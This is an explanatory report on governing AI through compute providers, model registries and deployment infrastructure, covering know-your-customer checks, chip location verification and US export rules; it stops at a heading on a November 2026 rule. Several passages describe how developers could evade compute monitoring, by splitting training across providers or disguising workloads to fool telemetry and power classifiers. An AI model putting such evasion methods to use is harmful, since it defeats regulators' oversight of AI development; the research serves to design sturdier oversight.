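# Regulating AI through compute providers, model registries and deployment infrastructure

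## What are the chokepoints in the AI stack, and what can be seen from each?

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing duties on the companies that build AI models and on the intermediaries those companies depend on. These intermediaries are the suppliers of computing power, the registers and websites that record or distribute models, and the services through which models reach the public. Regulation through intermediaries is common in other industries. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks must know their customers, keep records and act against illicit money flows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites both examples to argue that operators of large data centres could play a similar role for AI regulators.

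The AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, from chips and data centres through trained models to the services people use. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides it into seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications, platforms that turn digital output into real-world effects, and end users. One company can occupy several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, owns a large source of data in YouTube, develops models and offers applications that run on them. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore suggest attaching rules to the role a company plays at a given stage. A chokepoint is a layer where so few actors stand between a developer and its goal that a rule on them reaches most of the activity.

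### From chips to user

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre. A developer can rent these chips or own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. The AI divisions inside Google and Meta presumably run mostly on their parent companies' hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning some of their chips.

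Who holds the records of a developer's hardware use depends on whether the developer rents the hardware or owns it. A compute provider, a company that rents out or operates data-centre hardware for AI, has records of an outside customer's name and billing details, the hardware ordered and the hours it ran. When Google trains a model on its own chips, similar records exist, but only within Google, the company whose conduct is in question. Heim and colleagues therefore also count firms that serve only themselves as compute providers, so that a developer cannot avoid a rule by labelling its usage internal.

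The next stage is the training run, in which software passes over a very large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, written in powers of ten, such as 10^26. It depends on how many weights the model has, how much data it learns from, how often the run reuses that data, and the training algorithm. The compute provider can estimate this total. Without opening the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what the model is learning from or whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities, though the developer knows both.

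A training run produces a file containing the model's weights. This is the sharpest break in the chain, because the physical footprint shrinks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with thousands to train it. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new data, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The file can also be copied or stolen, and a regulator who could detect the training run from its electricity use has no comparable way to track the weights.

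From here the model can take one of two routes. In the first, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and many developers charge for it by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The operator of the interface therefore knows each customer's account and usage, and the requests themselves pass through its machines. These interfaces, along with cloud marketplaces for models, app stores, payment services and agent platforms, make up the deployment infrastructure.

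An application maker builds on the interface and knows things that nobody further up the stack does: what the product is for, who uses it, and what goes wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein think this layer gives lawmakers the most context, since a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check it against real cases. Only the user knows what happens to the output. Some of it passes through other companies, such as online marketplaces and freelance-work platforms, which Curl and Rozenshtein call the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. Those companies can block a suspicious purchase of chemicals, though they often cannot tell whether a person or AI software placed the order.

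A developer can instead release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a website called a model hub. Users then no longer have to go through the operator of a programming interface. Running the model on a private machine leaves no trace beyond the download, while running it on rented servers also leaves a billing record with a compute provider, which can close the account. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could not identify and stop one particular model without looking into the customer's code or data.

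The information available changes along the stack. Near the chips, regulators can see quantities but not purposes, and a restriction there limits medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work, as Curl and Rozenshtein note of export controls. Near the user, the purposes are clear, but information about them is spread across a great many companies.

### Two things called a model registry

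The phrase "model registry" has two meanings. The first is a government register of AI models, to which developers must or may submit entries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and would require developers to register each model before public release. It cites as precedents the US Food and Drug Administration's registers of medical devices and drugs, and the European Union's REACH regulation, which requires suppliers to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

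The other meaning of "model registry" is a model hub. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes hubs as a new kind of user-generated content platform, closer to a video-sharing site than to a public record office. The largest hub considered here is Hugging Face, which reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). About half the models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular, 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads.

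A hub has different powers from a register because it holds the model itself, not just statements about it. In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist-leaning section of the message board 4chan, let a chatbot based on it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive proposed leaving the model up with more disclaimers but without the one-click tools for trying it. Staff later blocked access altogether. Gorwa and Veale present this as a moderation puzzle, but it also shows that a hub has no power over copies visitors have already downloaded.

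An authority that only kept a register could not have done even that much. It would have known who was answerable for the model if Kilcher had been required to register it and had done so. To give registration practical force, McKernon and colleagues would require third parties that use frontier models to verify that the developer has registered them, which in effect relies on companies elsewhere in the stack to exclude unregistered models. Registers and hubs also cover different models. A government register can include closed models that never appear on a hub, such as those behind the main commercial chatbots. Most of the two million models on Hugging Face would fall far below any register's entry threshold.

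### Regulators, researchers and the public

"Transparency" is also a vague term unless one says who receives the information. A regulator may need confidential facts, such as a planned training run or a description of security measures, and can act on them without publishing them. Publication could expose trade secrets, and even a confidential file carries risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that commercially and strategically important information about compute may become a prime target for espionage once a regulator holds it. Heim and colleagues would in many cases leave records with the compute provider until the government had legal authority to ask for them.

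Outside researchers need bulk data, which they can use to check claims by companies and governments. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) measures how concentrated the open-model economy is using Hugging Face's entire history of model downloads, and releases the dataset with a live dashboard. Nothing equivalent exists for compute, so researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity of five leading developers, covering research, training and inference. Researchers can use these estimates to judge scale, but not to identify individual training runs.

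The public needs less information, mainly enough to decide whether to trust a model and to know whom to complain to. Hubs already provide some of it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, retrieves records through Hugging Face's programming interface, including a dataset's author, description, tags and number of downloads, according to its methodological note *Hugging Face*. Public access also lets outsiders test models, which a confidential filing would not. A graduate student tried the GPT-4chan demonstration four times with harmless tweets as prompts, got a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and posted the results on the model's discussion page.

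### What makes a good chokepoint

Five tests are useful in judging whether any of these layers is a good chokepoint. Few actors should control the layer, because a regulator can watch and penalise ten companies more easily than ten thousand. The activity should be hard to hide. The actors should be able to exclude someone, and their records should contain information a regulator needs. Developers should also have no easy substitute, since a rule on one supplier achieves little if they can switch to another that offers the same thing without it.

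Computing power does well on most of these, so much of the literature begins there. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI training sites are detectable because of their size. Training a leading model takes so many chips that the site needs industrial supplies of power and cooling, as well as construction permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Satellite images show many such sites, but some could be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal which models it holds or whether a frontier developer uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google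 and Meta together probably used less than half the world's supply.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object with finite capacity. Whoever possesses the chip can disconnect a user, and one customer's use of it prevents another's. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because a published method can be copied very easily. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is even more excludable when it is rented, because a cloud company can revoke access at once, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, whereas export restrictions on chips take time to have an effect.

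Compute, unlike the talent of a research team, can be quantified, because chips can be counted and each has a known speed. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would, at full speed, reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used that speed and that total as reporting thresholds. Real clusters run below full speed, so a training run of that size would take longer, but an inspector who knows the hardware and the dates of a run can still calculate the most compute it could have used.

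The supply chain is narrow at several points. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, the chip designer Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of its market, TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use. But Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on chips of its own design, so a regulator who watched only Nvidia's sales would miss most of Google's compute. Ownership of the finished hardware is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

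Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high on concentration. The concentration rating seems right for the few makers of leading models, but it would be wrong for the holders of an open-weight model, who may number in the millions.

The four properties do not by themselves answer the test about substitutes. A developer can move to a provider in another country, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the more effective a control is in the short run, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Better algorithms are also a substitute, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the main structural threat to the whole approach. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern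 Compute*, reply that as long as more compute keeps producing more capability, the most capable models will still come from a small number of actors. This is a sound reply for risks that only the very best models pose, but it does not help with specialised systems. Their own counterexample is AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures at a superhuman level after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, about a hundredth of what they attribute to models like GPT-4.

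The table sets out what the actor at each point can see and stop, with the registry divided into its two kinds.

| Point in the stack | Sees | Does not see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Who pays, which hardware, for how long, roughly how much compute | Training data, test results, the model's purpose | A customer's access to its chips |
| Registry: government register | Whatever the developer files | Models nobody files; later use, unless reported | Nothing alone; other companies can refuse unregistered models |
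| Registry: model hub | The uploading account, the files, the description, downloads | What people do with their copies | Further downloads from its own site |
| Deployment infrastructure | Customer accounts, volume of use, in some services the requests and answers | Copies on users' own hardware | An account, an app, or access to a model it hosts |

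## What can a compute provider know about its customers?

Most proposals for regulating AI through compute providers start from the billing records providers already hold and add as little as possible to them. Cloud companies offer privacy as part of what they sell, and some services are designed so that even the provider cannot see a customer's data.

### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify each customer and the customer's owners before serving them, and to keep records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending these rules from banks to compute providers, but only for customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model.

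One proposal would require providers to check their customers, starting at roughly the amount of compute that went into GPT-4, a level that only a handful of models had reached at the time. Orders of that size involve thousands of chips and tens of millions of dollars, so customers usually negotiate them with a sales team and the provider knows about them in advance. If a customer's needs grow over time, the provider would keep a running total and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

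The checks would run roughly as follows:

1. The provider identifies the company: its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, directors and board.
2. It identifies the people behind the company, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control or owns at least 25 per cent, and takes their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers.
3. It compares these details with government registries at home and abroad.
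4. The customer describes in general terms what the compute is for, and gives details of any subletting.
5. During the contract the provider watches for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run finished models.
6. The provider compares the customer with risk profiles that the government defines, and reports any match. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions or export list, money of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than current leading models need.
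7. It keeps a record of what it supplied or refused.

Most companies already have most of the paperwork, because they need it to open a bank account. The weak part is the statement of purpose. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will find it hard to verify, since training a large model and running one for many users both take a great deal of compute. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reach a similar view of the checks that chip exporters make on buyers. They rate thorough identity checks as an established method of medium effectiveness, and give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a buyer's stated use with its line of business. They also conclude that identity checks work only as a screen before the sale and cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

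### What banks' experience suggests

The banking rules that Egan and Heim take as their model are expensive. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget allotted $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules, including the cost of 350 staff.

Part of this money goes on suspicious-activity reports, which banks file when a customer's behaviour suggests a crime. Egan and Heim don't give the cost of these reports alone or estimate how much crime they prevent, so the precedent doesn't show whether the reports are worth their cost. It does show that private firms can run identity checks on a vast scale.

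Checks on compute should cost far less, because only a few companies can host a frontier training run and only a few customers want one. The difficulty is more likely to be that AI has no equivalent of FinCEN to receive the reports. FinCEN has its own investigators and belongs to a network of 166 national financial intelligence units that share what they learn. Egan and Heim propose that the US create a similar body for AI inside the Department of Commerce.

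From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements in US banking rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, along with more evasive behaviour by customers. A KYC duty for compute would probably need a similar early penalty, and regulators should expect the same reaction.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

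Heim and colleagues treat the customer check as part of a larger job for compute providers. They assign providers four roles, which differ considerably in how demanding they are and how ready providers are to perform them.

As a securer, the provider protects the model weights, algorithms and training data that customers keep on its machines. It controls the locks, guards, firmware updates and network defences, while the customer controls its own software and its employees' access. If both do their part, they can probably stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hacking groups, so Heim and colleagues want stricter security standards for any provider able to host frontier training.

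Record keeping is the easiest job, since providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. Governments could use aggregate records to see who has access to compute. Individual records link an amount of compute to a legal entity, so after an accident they help investigators find out who trained the system.

Suppose a customer says it used its chips to train several small models, which no rule covers, rather than one large model, which a rule does cover. The provider compares that statement with the usage pattern in its records and asks for an explanation if they do not match. Under one version of the scheme, the provider would tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

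A compute provider acting as an enforcer can refuse, slow or cut off service. It could hold back a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the authorities. Heim and colleagues would keep this role separate from verification. Police intelligence may justify cutting off a customer when the provider's own records do not, and a violation that the provider discovers may call for a fine rather than a cut-off.

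Record keeping and closing accounts have been assessed as highly feasible with present tools. Verification is harder and is the subject of most of the recent research.

### Telling training from inference

A provider's data differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. Names, addresses and internet locations are fairly easy to fake. Billing data, such as the type of chip and the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), are very hard to alter because the provider generates them itself. Technical measurements (power use, traffic between machines, and how busy each chip is) fall in between. Customers can distort these by changing how their software runs, though this usually makes it somewhat slower. In interviews with six commercial providers, Heim and colleagues found that firms often collect such measurements already, to improve their service.

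A frontier training run should stand out in this data. It occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant level, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic passes to or from the internet. Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text. Both process the text, but training then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and this backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one.

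Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier work that identified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, and warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from counters built into every recent Nvidia data-centre chip. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the harmless samples.

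That is about 30 wrong flags per thousand samples, which is too many to justify cutting a customer off automatically, though a provider could still reasonably ask the customer a question. A provider can also limit the test to customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, which exempts nearly all customers.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. Its accuracy averaged 95 per cent against new disguises, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader had studied its inner workings, which they compare to a developer stealing the regulator's software. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide than training on one, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the largest machines in the test had only eight.

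Readings from counters inside a chip are only as trustworthy as whoever takes them. In a rented data centre the provider takes them, and the customer can do little to interfere. A regulator that also distrusts the provider needs a measurement taken outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, and an additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28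 to 69 per cent.

For the newest test, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip draws during its operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

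That is an excellent result for a single chip. But separate monitors on 10,000 chips, with the same error rate, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to pool its evidence. The method also depends on an honest reference recording. Kimpson found that when the recording contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training later and give no sign of failure.

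These tests all indicate that a provider can recognise ordinary training if nobody disguises it, and that disguising it slows the customer down. They provide less evidence about how long the signature will last. Heim and colleagues expect it to drift as algorithms and hardware change, and reinforcement learning is a likely cause. In this method, a model learns from scored attempts at a task, and much of the compute goes to generating those attempts, which is inference done for the purpose of training.

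### Checks that rely on the chip

Customer checks assume that the chips are where the provider says they are. One way to check this is for a trusted server to send the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

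Signals travel more slowly and less directly through real networks than light does through a vacuum, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as one of the method's technical problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates the software version as a near-term option and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate the software version's effectiveness as high, but note that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

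They also rate inspector visits as highly effective, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved filling a site with dummy servers that carried copied serial-number stickers but would not have answered a cryptographic challenge. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

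The chip industry's position on location checks changed during 2026. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller specialist cloud companies outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delay, according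 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Location checks are already in use, but they only produce a report. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip that enforces location limits itself, points out that an exporter, regulator or inspector still has to act on what Nvidia's software finds. A chip in an approved building can also serve a customer anywhere in the world, so location checks complement KYC but cannot replace it.

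Proving what a chip has been used for is further off. Recent Nvidia chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read and that can issue signed statements about the software inside it. In principle, a customer could use it to prove that it ran a particular safety test, or left out a particular dataset, without revealing its code. But *5G CATS* reports that Nvidia's present service confirms only the state of the chip's firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated the more ambitious uses in commercial operation. A built-in meter that counts a chip's operations still needs research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so for now providers have to estimate the number.

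### Estimating compute from a bill

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a figure known as utilisation. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

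The bill shows the number of chips and the dates, which together give 21.6 million chip-hours. The provider has to guess utilisation unless it measures chip activity. The total would be 2.3 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent utilisation, 3.9 × 10^25 at 50 per cent and 7.8 × 10^25 at full speed. The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large language models in 8-bit formats, so a provider that assumed the wrong format could be wrong by a factor of two.

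Such assumptions can also change published estimates. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the run would need about 38,000 at the same utilisation.

The estimate is also an upper limit for any one model, because developers use some of the chips for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim note that total compute may be two to four times that of the final training run. In the example, the finished model might account for only 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. A rule based on customers' totals would therefore apply to some developers whose largest model is well under the threshold. A high total is an acceptable reason to question a customer, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

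### Customers who split their work

A customer could divide the same job among three providers, each of which would see about 10^25 operations. Each provider's records would depend on how the customer divided the job.

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Days | Total each provider sees | Top speed each provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10^19 per second |
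| Three providers in turn | 10,000 | 30 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10^19 per second |
| Three providers at once | 3,333 | 90 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^18 per second |

If the duty to check customers began at 3 × 10^25 operations, each provider in the cases where the computation was split between providers would see about 35 per cent of that amount, too little to trigger even the warning at 50 per cent.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers avoided this by splitting their transactions into smaller sums, a practice called structuring, and Congress made it a crime. A compute law could also make it a crime to split purchases to stay under a threshold, but a prosecutor would first have to find out that seemingly separate customers were the same one.

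Heim and colleagues advise providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as how much, because a customer that uses three providers in turn to stay under the compute threshold at each one still needs the full cluster every time. A rule that covered any customer able to reach the threshold within 90 days would catch this customer at the first provider.

Splitting the work among three providers at once also lowers the rate, but it slows training. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and the fast links for this are inside a data centre. Between providers, the data must travel over slower connections, and each company meters the traffic and sometimes bills for it, which creates another record of the customer's activity. This defence will weaken if developers get better at training across distant sites.

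A more general response is to let providers compare customer records. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection allows two companies to find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Egan and Heim recommend such a scheme, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and they ask the government for guidance. Matching works only if the same owner appears in both sets of records, so the defence depends on checks on beneficial owners and shell companies. It also requires providers to keep records on customers some way below the threshold.

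Rahman and Tajdari report an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that regulators can detect training split across providers, provided that each provider can reliably identify the kind of work running on its chips. The recent classification results support that condition for ordinary workloads, and less firmly for disguised ones. Splitting is a serious weakness of any rule applied to each provider's totals separately. Providers can make this weakness much smaller by pooling their records and also monitoring speed, though a provider in a country outside the scheme would bring it back.

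### Developers that own their data centres

KYC has no purpose when the customer and the provider are the same company. The regulator instead has to determine whether the company's account of its own usage is true. This applies to much of the world's AI hardware. By Epoch AI's count, five companies hold most AI compute, and all of them except Oracle develop their own models. That count covers all AI chips, so it does not show what share of frontier training runs on developers' own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so outside providers do hold records of two of the most important developers.

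However, a developer that rents compute is not necessarily independent of its provider. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. Such partners both gain from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

The proposed responses borrow from other regulated industries. Owners would declare the location and capacity of each large cluster, and inspectors would make spot checks. A register of chip sales and transfers would let a regulator compare the hardware a company has declared with what it has bought. Rewards for whistleblowers would make false reports riskier, since many employees would know about a large training run. In the longer term, governments could license large compute owners, or use competition law to limit the partnerships that most encourage collusion.

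Technical monitoring is harder here than in a rented data centre because the owner controls all the software and could forge a chip's readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier would need counters that the owner cannot tamper with, signed data that nobody can replace on the way to the regulator, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. They leave building that hardware as an open problem.

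An outside power meter avoids some of this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in a whole facility's electricity supply. About once a second, the chips in a large run finish calculating and pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale trials, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result.

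The power data came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise finds that outside sensors could be added to existing chips but pose unsolved technical problems.

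## What have governments required of compute providers?

Governments have asked for far less monitoring than research suggests is possible. The United States has made most of the attempts to regulate compute providers. In 2023 it sought information about every very large computing cluster, regardless of who used it. By the end of 2026 its main aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips.

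### Reporting duties and quotas, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to describe the training run, their security measures and their safety test results. Anyone who possessed a computing cluster with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had to report its location and total computing power. This requirement covered companies that trained models on their own machines as well as companies that rented machines out, so it reached the developers that customer checks miss.

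The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed that September to make the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule.

Under the same order, Commerce proposed in January 2024 that US cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and its owners, and require their foreign resellers to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Egan and Heim had wanted checks only on customers using frontier amounts of compute. The Commerce proposal covered foreign accounts of any size, including those running ordinary websites, but left out American customers, including AI developers. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. The proposed identity checks rested partly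 on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so they still had a legal basis after Biden's order ended.

In its last days, the Biden administration moved from reporting requirements to export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted exports of advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. It allowed no such exports to the bottom tier, which included China, and set quotas for the middle tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the quotas as a way to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, defined as 10^26 operations.

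The quotas used total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in guidance on the rule that chips bought under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's quota. A data-centre operator could instead apply for approval as a "validated end user" and receive its own allocation. This would have given operators a commercial reason to let American officials examine their ownership and security arrangements, which no earlier proposal had done.

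The government never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner countries, the bureau announced that it would not enforce it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another law firm, O'Melveny, told clients that they could keep shipping to countries whose imports the rule would have capped, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

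The announcement also left it unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries needed a licence. About a year later, Commerce said in guidance issued over a weekend that they did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that data centres could keep using the chips they already had, and that nobody knew how many had been shipped in the meantime.

### Buying chips and renting them

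In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which it reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The change covers chips already on sale in the US with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026).

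For some of these sales, the rule requires customer checks and lists of remote users, which is a form of know-your-customer duty. It applies to compute inside China, where American officials have little chance of checking these lists against the machines. The Institute for Progress (2026), a US think tank, estimated that the rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips. That would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as the AI chips China could make for itself in the year.

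For many years, US export law barely restricted renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100 chips could therefore use them remotely in a Malaysian data center.

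The first move to close this gap came in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026. The bill would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. That would settle a legal doubt, because the bureau has traditionally regulated goods in transit and remote access involves no shipment, as Gear Live noted. The Senate had not voted by the summer. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the bill as upcoming legislation. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, dates from June 2026.

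The issue then became politically urgent because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed did not exist before 2023, but its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, according to customs records analysed by Bloomberg and cited by Dubitsky (2026) in *Nvidia*. Dubitsky also cites a *Financial Times* report that the Singapore arm of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral.

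Reports on the case tend to confuse moving restricted chips into China without a licence, which was already illegal, with renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia, which was outside export controls on the bureau's own published opinions. The financing also exposes a weakness in ownership checks. A check on everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company would miss a lender, even one with a claim on the whole business. It is harder to tell whether such a claim would count as control, and a provider would have to read the loan agreement to find out.

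### The rule of 19 November 2026

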